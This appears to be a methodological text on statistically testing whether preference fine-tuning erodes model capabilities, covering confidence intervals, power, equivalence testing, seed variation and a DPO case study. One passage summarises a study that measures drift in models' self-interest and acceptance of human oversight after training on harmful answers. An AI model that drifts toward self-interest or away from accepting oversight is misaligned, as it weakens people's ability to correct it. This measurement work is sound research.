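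For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, it gives almost the same result as the Wilson interval, from 84% to 99.9%. For the starting checkpoint, with 160 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the usual one.

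In a paired comparison, the number of questions whose result changes can matter more than the length of the test. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model fails 4 of 50 questions it used to get right and gets no new ones right. The paired formula gives an interval from −15.5 to −0.5 points, which excludes zero. But if losses and gains were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. If no results change, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that loses almost 6% of the wider pool of questions would lose none of these 50 about 5% of the time.

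Bowyer and colleagues give evaluations before and after RLHF as an example of paired data. Their method for such data assigns each model a hidden score on every question and counts the answer as right when the score is above zero. The two models' hidden scores are correlated because the same questions tend to be difficult for both. The method draws 10,000 possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by how well it explains the observed results, and reports the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. In their simulations, the method did much better on small paired tests than any of the non-Bayesian intervals. Starting assumptions can affect a Bayesian result when data are scarce, but in most of their checks with mismatched assumptions, the method still did at least as well as the usual interval.

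A researcher who only needs a p-value can use the exact McNemar test, which does not depend on the bell curve. *evalci*, a free software package for comparing evaluations, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 items have changed (Chandrahas, 2026). The 200-question example falls below that threshold. The exact test gives it a p-value of 0.24, while the simple bell-curve version would give 0.16.

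### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real drop of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Let δ be the drop they want to detect and d the share of items that change in either direction. From the paired formula,

SE² = (d − δ²) / n

A drop is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured drops scatter around the true drop δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84 SE. For 80% of them to be significant, δ − 0.84 SE must equal 1.96 SE, so δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

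n ≈ 7.85 (d − δ²) / δ²

If fine-tuning switches the answers to 10% of the questions between right and wrong, a test needs about 306 questions to detect a drop of 5 points, 1,950 for 2 points and 7,840 for 1 point. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. If 20% of the answers switch, each of these numbers about doubles.

With 200 questions and 9% of the items changing, as in the example, the smallest drop detectable with 80% power is 5.8 points. A true drop of 3 points would reach significance less than a third of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 780 questions. A short test also exaggerates the losses it detects. The confidence interval has a half-width of about 4 points, so a measured drop must exceed 4 points to be significant, and any significant drop would overstate a true loss of 3 points.

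Some published differences are far too small for ordinary benchmarks to confirm. In Kim and colleagues' Llama experiment, accuracy fell only 0.15 points less after training on the pairs chosen by BALIGN than after training on a random selection. If 10% of the answers differed between the two trained models, confirming that gap would take about 350,000 questions.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on a worked example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. Because of an arithmetic error, the example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models, when the assumed correlation between them gives 1/12. Correcting this lowers the number of questions to about 730. The advice is still reasonable because the calculation leaves out randomness in the models' answers, which would raise the number.

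Researchers don't know before training what share of items will change, so they have to estimate it from earlier runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this implies that about 16% of the items differ. A model and its starting checkpoint may differ on fewer items than two unrelated models, but not always. Only about 3% of the answers changed in Yuan's extraction test, while more than 20% changed in Harmon and colleagues' Llama model after instruction tuning.

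### Results from tests of 150 to 198 questions

*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) illustrates these limits. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Arabic poetry, proverbs or cultural knowledge to see whether training in one area helped or harmed performance in another. They used supervised training, not preference fine-tuning, but the before-and-after comparison is the same. The tests had 150 questions on idioms, 198 on proverbs and 180 on culture, and each model took each test three times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

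On the cultural test, about 9% of answers changed after training on poetry or proverbs, with 185 gains and 189 losses in total. Averaged over the four models, changes on the three tests ranged from −0.46 to +2.33 points for the four main training sets. Attia and colleagues could not distinguish most of these changes from chance.

A single run could be misleading. After training on poetry, Llama-3.1-8B gained 10.0, 8.0 and 2.7 points on idioms in its three runs, and only the 10.0-point gain was statistically significant.

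The size of a change was also a poor guide to its significance. In one run, Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, lost only 3.5 points on proverbs after training on cultural data, but the loss was significant (p = 0.039). That result is consistent with 8 items lost and 1 gained. Llama's 8-point gain on 150 items was not significant, which is possible only if more than 30 answers changed, including many from right to wrong. A small change can be better evidence than a large one if nearly all the changed answers moved in the same direction.

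Attia and colleagues describe their findings as a limit on what current Arabic test sets can show, not as evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated. Similarly, when studies of capability loss find "no significant drop" on tests of this size, there may still have been a drop that the tests were too small to detect.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information about the model's accuracy than ten questions about ten different passages.

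Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat each passage and its questions as a unit. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the correction roughly tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative for that model as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The correction matters for findings such as the multilingual losses in *CapTrack*, because translations of one problem are not separate tests of arithmetic.

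For a before-and-after comparison, the correction applies to the differences:

SE = √( sum over passages of (sum of (item difference − Δ) within the passage)² ) / n

Suppose the 200 questions in the example are about 40 passages, with five questions each. If no passage has more than one loss or gain, the half-width stays at about 4.1 points. But if the 12 losses come from only four passages and the 6 gains from two, with three changes in each, the half-width rises to 7.1 points, which cancels most of the benefit of pairing.

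The number of groups can matter more than the number of questions. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems that one small model had answered and recorded how much its accuracy varied between sets.

| Set of 100 problems | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
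|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% |

A standard approximation explains most of the increase. If each source supplies m problems, and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

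Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for this model. With ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8, which would raise an ordinary standard error of 3.4 points to about 9.4, close to the 9.2 observed. The table shows a ratio larger than 2.8 because the sets in the first row used a large share of the available templates, which made those sets unusually alike. Because the correlation is so high, doubling the problems per template from five to ten reduces the error by only about 2%, so a larger test needs new templates to reduce it much further.

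Clustered methods also become unreliable when there are few clusters. When Qiu used a bootstrap that resampled whole templates instead of single problems, the 95% intervals from ten templates contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time for samples from two projects and 0% for samples from one. The alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier evaluations that cover more sources. For problems generated from templates, Qiu recommends at least 15 different source questions.

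These results concern the accuracy of single models. The correlation for before-and-after differences could be higher or lower, so a researcher comparing checkpoints should estimate it from those differences.

### Question noise and answer noise

Another source of chance is the model's own sampling, which can make it answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. If the model answers each of n questions K times and the researcher averages the results, the two combine as follows:

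SE² = ( variance between questions + average variance between answers / K ) / n

Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between answers to the same question averages 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

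K answers to the same question should not be counted as K independent questions. Yuan's 1,280 answers to each test, for example, came from 160 questions. The correct calculation first averages the scores of the answers to each question, then treats the 160 averages as the sample.

Repeated answers help most in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the question noise but not the answer noise. Question noise shrinks because the same questions tend to be difficult for both models. Wang gives approximate figures for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems.

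| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers per question | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

An experiment on SWE-bench Verified comes closer to a study of fine-tuning, because it compared two training runs from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors. The question noise was about a sixth as large as the answer noise, so more averaging would have raised it further.

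In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget first on new questions and then, when those ran out, on new prompt wordings. This does not contradict the case for repeated answers, because Messing was estimating accuracy rather than a paired difference, so the questions' varying difficulty did not cancel out. Repeated answers are often the better use of the budget when a researcher compares a model with its starting checkpoint on a fixed benchmark.

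### Lower temperature

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of the example above, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance of success was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single answer at the normal temperature, and averaging several answers per question can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the balance of the two kinds of noise changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but the total did not.

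Temperature can also change the score itself. If a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between one third and 100%, its expected accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Zero temperature does not guarantee repeatable results. Messing cites measurements in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine points.

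### The claim that an interval supports

Some papers report only the noise from sampling answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested fixed checkpoints on competition mathematics with three sampling seeds, averaging 32 answers per problem for each seed. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from the AMC competition and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 from the harder AIME. Even though each AIME score averages 960 answers, a one-point difference between two models could be noise.

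These figures would not show how the models compare on other competition problems, because every run used the same problems. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, only answer noise matters. A claim that a model has lost mathematical ability is about generalised accuracy, so its interval must also include question noise. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

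The wording of the prompt adds error that more questions cannot reduce. In Messing's MMLU experiment, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A before-and-after comparison cancels this effect if it is the same for both models, but preference fine-tuning may change it. Suppose the measured difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the 200-question example, this raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.6 points. With 20,000 questions and one prompt, the error from the questions would be only 0.2 points, but the total would still be 1.5. Averaging over four prompts would halve the error from wording.

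When a language model judges the answers, the choice of judge can matter even more. Messing had three judges rate responses to 141 items from a safety benchmark, and differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in the result. Adding questions would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting for an unusually strict or lenient judge. In Messing's simulations, such intervals therefore missed the true value more often as the number of questions grew.

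### Several benchmarks at once

Suppose preference fine-tuning has had no effect on any of ten benchmarks, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects below 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, and reports the results with the k smallest p-values as effects.

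Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.0052, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, four benchmarks show a significant change. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg three.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores for nine models, correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, though each would have been significant without it. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points on a test of 14,042 questions. Only average scores were available, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

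The same problem weakens the main positive finding of Attia and colleagues. Training on poetry raised accuracy on idioms by an average of 2.33 points, with a p-value of 0.021. But four training sets and three tests make 12 such averages, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0042. Results from individual runs should be treated with even more caution. Four models with three runs each bring the number of comparisons to 144. If training had no effect, about seven of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the paper discusses five significant ones.

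Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter, so researchers looking for harm will miss more real losses. They can reduce this problem by naming a few main benchmarks in advance and correcting only for those. They can still report the other benchmarks with their intervals and treat any apparent losses as leads to test again on new questions.

Several weak results can also add up to a strong one. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's difference by its standard error to get a z-score, and combining k independent benchmarks as

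combined z = (sum of the z-scores) / √k

The 200-question example has a z-score of −1.42, which is not significant. Four separate benchmarks with the same result would have a combined z-score of −2.84 (p ≈ 0.005), even though none of the drops would be significant alone. But as with an average, gains on some benchmarks can offset a serious loss on another in the combined score.

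## How can a study show that nothing important was lost?

A test with too few questions will miss even a large loss, so a finding of "no significant drop" does not show that a model kept its ability. If a non-significant result counted as proof of retention, researchers could get that proof by shortening their tests.

The mistake is common in studies of compressed models, where developers often claim that nothing was lost. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims and found none where the developers had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a single task. When the acceptable difference was set at 2 points, about 70% of the comparisons showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence.

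### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin m before seeing the results, assumes that the true change is at least that large, and looks for evidence against this assumption. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks each direction separately. If Δ is the measured change and SE its paired standard error, the test requires both

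(Δ + m) / SE > 1.645, which rules out a loss of m or more

(Δ − m) / SE < −1.645, which rules out a gain of m or more

Passing both tests is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −m and +m. The confidence level is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

In the earlier 200-question example, the model lost 12 items and gained 6, a change of −3 points with a standard error of 2.1. With a 5-point margin, the first ratio is 0.95, so the test fails. At the same rates on 2,000 questions, the ratio is 3.0 and the test passes. The table adds two other invented results on 2,000 questions.

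| Lost and gained items | 90% interval (points) | Shows a drop? | Rules out a 5-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 6 of 200 | −6.5 to +0.5 | No | No |
| 120 and 60 of 2,000 | −4.1 to −1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 and 60 of 2,000 | −0.9 to +0.9 | No | Yes |
| 240 and 60 of 2,000 | −10.4 to −7.6 | Yes | No |

Both results in the second row can be true because the model did get worse, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which uses logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports both results for four models. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for each model, but no difference was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

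Testing for capability loss requires only half of TOST. A model that gains 7 points in arithmetic fails an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though it has not lost ability. A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two conditions, that the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) used this test to check whether models kept their accuracy when another model challenged their answers, with a 5-point margin fixed before the main runs. The trained model passed with an interval from −1.5 to +6.1 points, which would have failed an equivalence test. The base model clearly failed, with an interval from −28.8 to −13.5.

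The number of questions needed for 80% power follows from the paired standard error. If d is the share of items that change and δ the true drop,

n ≈ 6.18 (d − δ²) / (m − δ)²

If 9% of questions switch between right and wrong after fine-tuning and the margin is 5 points, a non-inferiority test needs about 220 questions when there is no true drop in accuracy and 1,380 when the true drop is 3 points. The number grows without limit as the true drop approaches the margin.

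Singh uses the same constant, 6.18, to plan TOST, but this gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero, because the result can then fail either of the two one-sided tests. TOST needs a constant of about 8.56 for 80% power. Singh's figures are correct for non-inferiority. The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change, not on how hard the test is. With a 2-point margin, MMLU needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder science test, needs only 749 because compression changes fewer of its answers. Preference fine-tuning may need more questions. If 22% of answers change, about as many as in Harmon and colleagues' Llama model after instruction tuning, a 2-point margin requires 3,400.

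### Who sets the margin

The margin is the largest capability loss that counts as unimportant, so researchers cannot choose it by statistics alone. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differed in how they route tokens to specialised subnetworks. With a margin of 0.02 on the prediction loss, 5 of 10 pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03, all 10 did. The study also included a router known to perform differently, by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). The widest margin tried, 0.05, was too wide to be useful because even this router would have counted as equivalent.

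*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the best models differed from a weaker group by 30 to 48 points. Five points is small by comparison, but it could still matter to somebody using the model. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. Disagreement over individual translations is also a weak guide, because a difference in the average can matter even when single ratings are noisy. The paper also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

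A better way to choose the margin is to start with the consequences of the loss. If an assistant handles 1,000 requests of some kind each day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 20 more failures a day. The people who would have to deal with those failures are better placed to judge how much loss is acceptable than the people who trained the model and want to release it.

How much a loss matters also depends on the starting accuracy. A 5-point loss raises the error rate from 40% to 45% for a model that starts at 60% accuracy, but triples it, from 2.5% to 7.5%, for a model that starts at 97.5%.

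Losses within the margin can also add up over successive updates. If a developer tests each of five updates against the previous version with a 2-point margin, each could lose almost 2 points and still pass, leaving the last almost 10 points worse than the original. Testing every update against the same early checkpoint prevents this.

A researcher who doesn't want to choose a margin can report the smallest one that the data support and let readers apply their own limits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this for models' reports about their own computation. For non-inferiority, the smallest margin is the lower end of the 90% interval, so the 200-question test rules out a loss of more than 6.5 points and the 2,000-question test rules out a loss of more than 4.1.

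### A margin for each task

The average loss across tasks can be within the margin even when the loss on one task is well outside it. If two tasks don't change and a third loses 9 points, the average loss is 3 points, which is within a 5-point margin. Each task therefore needs to be judged separately against its own margin, with enough questions to tell whether the loss is within it.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with inference-optimized versions of the same model on 220 prompts in five domains. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the equivalence margin was 0.3 points. Storing the model with 4 bits per parameter changed the average rating by 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, so the two versions were equivalent overall. But on the 40 Chinese prompts,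 the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.10, so a loss larger than the margin can't be ruled out. The 3-bit version lost 0.70 points overall, but the loss was only 0.09 on simple arithmetic, compared with 1.11 on harder problems.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested whether a system that inserts domain knowledge into a model's prompt caused harm on questions outside the domain. In the riskiest group, 40 comparisons in which the system had inserted material by mistake, scores on a five-point scale changed by −0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. Because the interval included zero but extended beyond the margin of 0.25, the paper correctly reported that it had detected no regression but had not established equivalence.

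Researchers may also want to claim that a model kept its ability on every task. If the claim requires the model to pass the test for every task, they don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a true loss beyond the margin on even one task would block the claim 95% of the time. However, this requirement lowers the study's overall power. With ten independent tests and 80% power on each, a model that had lost nothing would pass them all only 11% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 98% power on each test, which requires more than twice as many questions.

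### Yuan's test of three tasks

Yuan made equivalence testing the main analysis of the DPO experiment on company filings, and knew of no earlier DPO study that had done so with a plan written beforehand. The training objective was

loss = −ln σ(margin) − 0.5 × log-probability per token of the preferred answer

where "margin" is the preference margin, not the equivalence margin. Averaging over tokens kept the long preferred answers from winning on length alone. The last part, the retention term, rewards high probability for the preferred answers in order to limit likelihood displacement. Yuan used LoRA in only 8 of the model's 32 layers, so the trainable parameters amounted to about 0.03% of the total.

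The plan set an equivalence margin of 5 points, which is 8 of the 160 questions in each test. A task passed if the 90% intervals across the eight training seeds and across the questions were both inside the margin, and at least seven of the eight seeds were within 5 points of the starting score. If all three tasks had passed, Yuan would have concluded that DPO had preserved the model's abilities on them. The table gives the results in percent and points.

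| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across seeds | Interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calling | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

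Routing failed by any standard, and all eight seeds lost far more than 5 points. Extraction passed every condition. Tool calling would have passed if Yuan had looked only at the seeds, but it failed because one of its two intervals includes losses slightly larger than the margin. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real. A non-inferiority test would have given the same result.

For tool calling, the interval across seeds shows how much the average loss might change if somebody repeated the training and used the same 160 questions. It is narrow because the eight runs gave similar results. The interval across questions shows how much the loss might change with another 160 questions of the same kind. It is wider because five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 losses, and another test might contain two such questions, or eight. If the 45 losses had fallen on 45 different questions,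 this interval would have run from about −4.2 to −2.8, and tool calling would have passed.

Neither interval covers both sources of random variation. Adding the two variances gives a rough combined interval, which is slightly too wide because it counts some of the noise twice. For extraction, the combined interval would run from about −2.5 to +1.5 points, still well inside the margin.

The 5-point margin is harder to defend. Yuan calls it a researcher's judgement and justifies it partly by the high chance of passing if nothing had changed. That suggests the test is feasible, but it doesn't show that a 5-point loss is harmless. The average loss was within the margin even though the tool-calling error rate almost quadrupled, from 1.25% to 4.77%.

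### A scoring rule that produced a false collapse

In a pilot run, extraction seemed to collapse about halfway through training. The scorer required an exact match, and accuracy for one seed fell to 55.0%. Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 differed from the reference only in how they named the section of the filing, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Yuan wrote a rule that treated the two forms as the same, finalized it before the main runs and applied it to every model. Over all eight seeds, accuracy at this point in training was 61.6% by exact matching and 98.8% by the new rule.

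Exact matching would probably have changed the final conclusion too. About 9% of extraction answers still used the short form at the end of training, so exact matching would have put accuracy at about 88%. If the starting checkpoint nearly always wrote the full form, extraction would have failed the 5-point margin.

The more lenient rule measures whether the model found the right section, so it suits a claim about lost ability. The stricter rule still matters to a company whose software accepts only "Item 1". The result of an equivalence test depends on how the scorer defines a correct answer, so the plan should state whether the study is about lost ability or about giving answers in the required format. Singh found a simpler case, in which a different rule for extracting the final answer raised one unchanged model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%.

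### The moment of the test

The verdicts also depend on when training stopped. The next table shows the percent accuracy under the lenient scoring rule, averaged over the eight seeds.

| Training step | Extraction | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 91.9 |
| 24–30 | 99.5 | 93.9 |
| 84–98 | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| 112–138 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| 180 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

After training began, tool calling scored highest at the final checkpoint. Halfway through, its score was down almost 10 points on average, and one seed had fallen to 76.9%. Routing was also lowest around the halfway point in most runs. Stopping early to limit the damage could therefore have meant stopping at the worst point for two of the three tasks. Extraction improved at first but was still declining at the end, so longer training might have changed the conclusion for that task.

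Yuan chose step 180 in advance, so the good result for tool calling didn't come from picking the best checkpoint afterward. But the result supports a claim only about that step, and a team that uses another checkpoint has to test that one.

### Variation between training seeds

The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Yuan's runs differed only in the seed, but their final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. A study with only one of these runs could have reported a loss of anywhere from 17 to 45 points. Extraction changes ranged from −3.8 to +2.5 points. The preference margin varied much less, from 6.1 to 7.7, so runs that made similar progress on the preference data had different side effects.

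In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO raised the main score, which measures what the training targeted, by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. This shows that the gain is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the model lost capabilities elsewhere.

Other studies give a rough idea of how much benchmark scores vary between seeds. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.8 points on four general benchmarks after DPO with three seeds. One of these was MMLU, where the models scored about 25%, the level of guessing, so stable scores there are not evidence of stable ability. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model for images and text with GRPO, also with three seeds. The standard deviation was 1.1 points for all questions combined but 3.4 points on a test of reading scientific charts. The average of several benchmarks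 can therefore vary much less between seeds than a single benchmark does.

More questions cannot replace more training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats seeds as the units of replication for this reason, since 200 test questions are not 200 separate trainings. For k seeds, the 90% interval has a half-width of

t × s / √k

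where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. With the 2.28-point standard deviation of Yuan's extraction results, the half-width is 1.5 points for eight seeds, 2.2 for five and 3.8 for three. With a single run, nobody can calculate it. One run can still support a claim about that particular model, which may be all a company needs before a release, but not a claim about the training method.

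### The limits of Yuan's result

Yuan's study is a good example of the method but provides only narrow evidence about DPO. One person ran it on one model with 4 billion parameters, and all three tasks concern company filings and require a strict output format. Other language models generated the test questions and much of the training data. The study did not test translation, general knowledge or mathematics, so its extraction result cannot show that DPO preserves those abilities.

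The cause of the damage is also unclear. Yuan suspects a format mismatch, because most of the preferred answers were long analyses and routing requires only a label. But extraction also requires a short, fixed format, and it did not show the same damage. Three tasks are too few to separate the effect of format from those of difficulty and overlap with the preference data.

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, tests and margins before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Two of Yuan's seeds repeated pilot runs, but leaving them out gives changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points and the same three verdicts. The lack of an outside record of the plan's date is harder to dismiss. Yuan's own files date the plan to June 2026, but the repository became public only in October, after the experiments.

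Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, avoided this problem by registering the plan with the Open Science Framework, an outside service that records when a plan is filed. When the plan changed, Li filed a dated amendment before the released model had made any test predictions. Registration cannot undo earlier use of a test, however, and Li disclosed that this was the second use of the same test questions and that earlier results on them had influenced three design choices.

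### Null comparisons and positive controls

An equivalence test may pass only because the researcher underestimated the noise, which makes the interval too narrow, or because the questions are so easy that a damaged model would still answer them correctly. Two checks borrowed from laboratory measurement can reveal these problems. A null comparison measures a difference known to be zero, and a positive control measures one known to exist.

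Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used both to study changes in behaviour, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs. The models were Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and had another model paraphrase each question in six ways. The test also included 35 harmful requests. The main measure was the share of answers that a classifier judged acceptable.

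The null comparison used two full sets of answers from each of 40 model versions and settings. The true difference between two sets from the same model is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals, or 2 of 40, should exclude zero by chance. On self-interest, exactly 2 did. If 10 had, the intervals would have been too narrow to support a claim of equivalence.

For the positive control, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, not the original model. This matters because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. When Qwen reasoned before answering, training only on the harmful answers reduced its acceptable answers on self-interest by 12 points, so the test could detect a real change.

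In the same experiment, when three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's score on self-interest stayed within 3 points of the comparison model's. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model scored 30 points lower. The null result was precise and met the usual statistical standard, but it held only for the setting tested. A claim that a model kept a capability should therefore name the prompt, the sampling settings and the reasoning mode, and a model that people will use in two modes should be tested in both.

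A combined score would also have hidden the change. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, fully harmful training changed the overall share of acceptable answers by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), while self-interest fell by about 18 points.

This study measured behaviour rather than accuracy, and it produced the changes through supervised training of two fairly small models. Kaplan calculated the equivalence bounds after seeing the data, so they describe how precise the results were but do not test a limit set in advance. The same checks can be used for preference fine-tuning with little change.

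Kaplan's earlier study of cheaper model versions included a null comparison. It used a method of generating text that, in theory, leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so any consistent difference in ratings pointed to an error in the code. This exposed two defects during development. A researcher working on DPO could run a similar check by running the whole training program with a learning rate of zero. The saved model should then score the same as the starting checkpoint, apart from sampling noise, and a larger difference would point to a fault in saving, loading or prompting.

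The 3-bit models from that study could serve as an easy positive control. Compressing Qwen to 3 bits cut the number of hard mathematical problems it solved from 19 of 27 to 12, but it still solved 39 of 40 simple arithmetic problems. A preference-tuned model that keeps its score on simple arithmetic could still have lost much of its ability to solve harder problems.

### A minimum design for a small team

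A careful study does not have to use much computing power. Yuan's eight training runs fit within two periods of the GPU allowance on Kaggle, an online data science platform. The following design assumes a small open model, DPO and five tests with at least 1,000 questions each.

1. Save the checkpoint just before preference fine-tuning. Choose the tests by their distance from the preference data, and include at least one unrelated task. Replace any test on which the starting checkpoint scores near 100% or near the level of guessing.
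2. Ask the people who will use the model how large a loss they could accept on each task. With a 3-point margin and 10% of answers changing, 1,000 independent questions give about 80% power for non-inferiority even if the true loss is half a point.
3. Test the starting checkpoint twice, then test a 3-bit copy of it. If the two runs of the same model differ by more than the intervals allow, fix the method. If a test shows no loss in the damaged copy, find harder questions.
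4. Train one pilot model and read at least 100 of its answers on each test, including some that the scorer marked right. Settle the scoring rules, and leave this model out of the final analysis.
5. Register the tests, margins, scoring rules, final training step and number of seeds with a service that records the date.
6. Train five models with new seeds, and one control by supervised training on the preferred answers alone. Test them all in every mode that users will have.
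7. For each task, calculate one 90% interval across the questions, after averaging each question over the seeds, and another across the seeds. Claim retention only where the lower ends of both are above −3 points.

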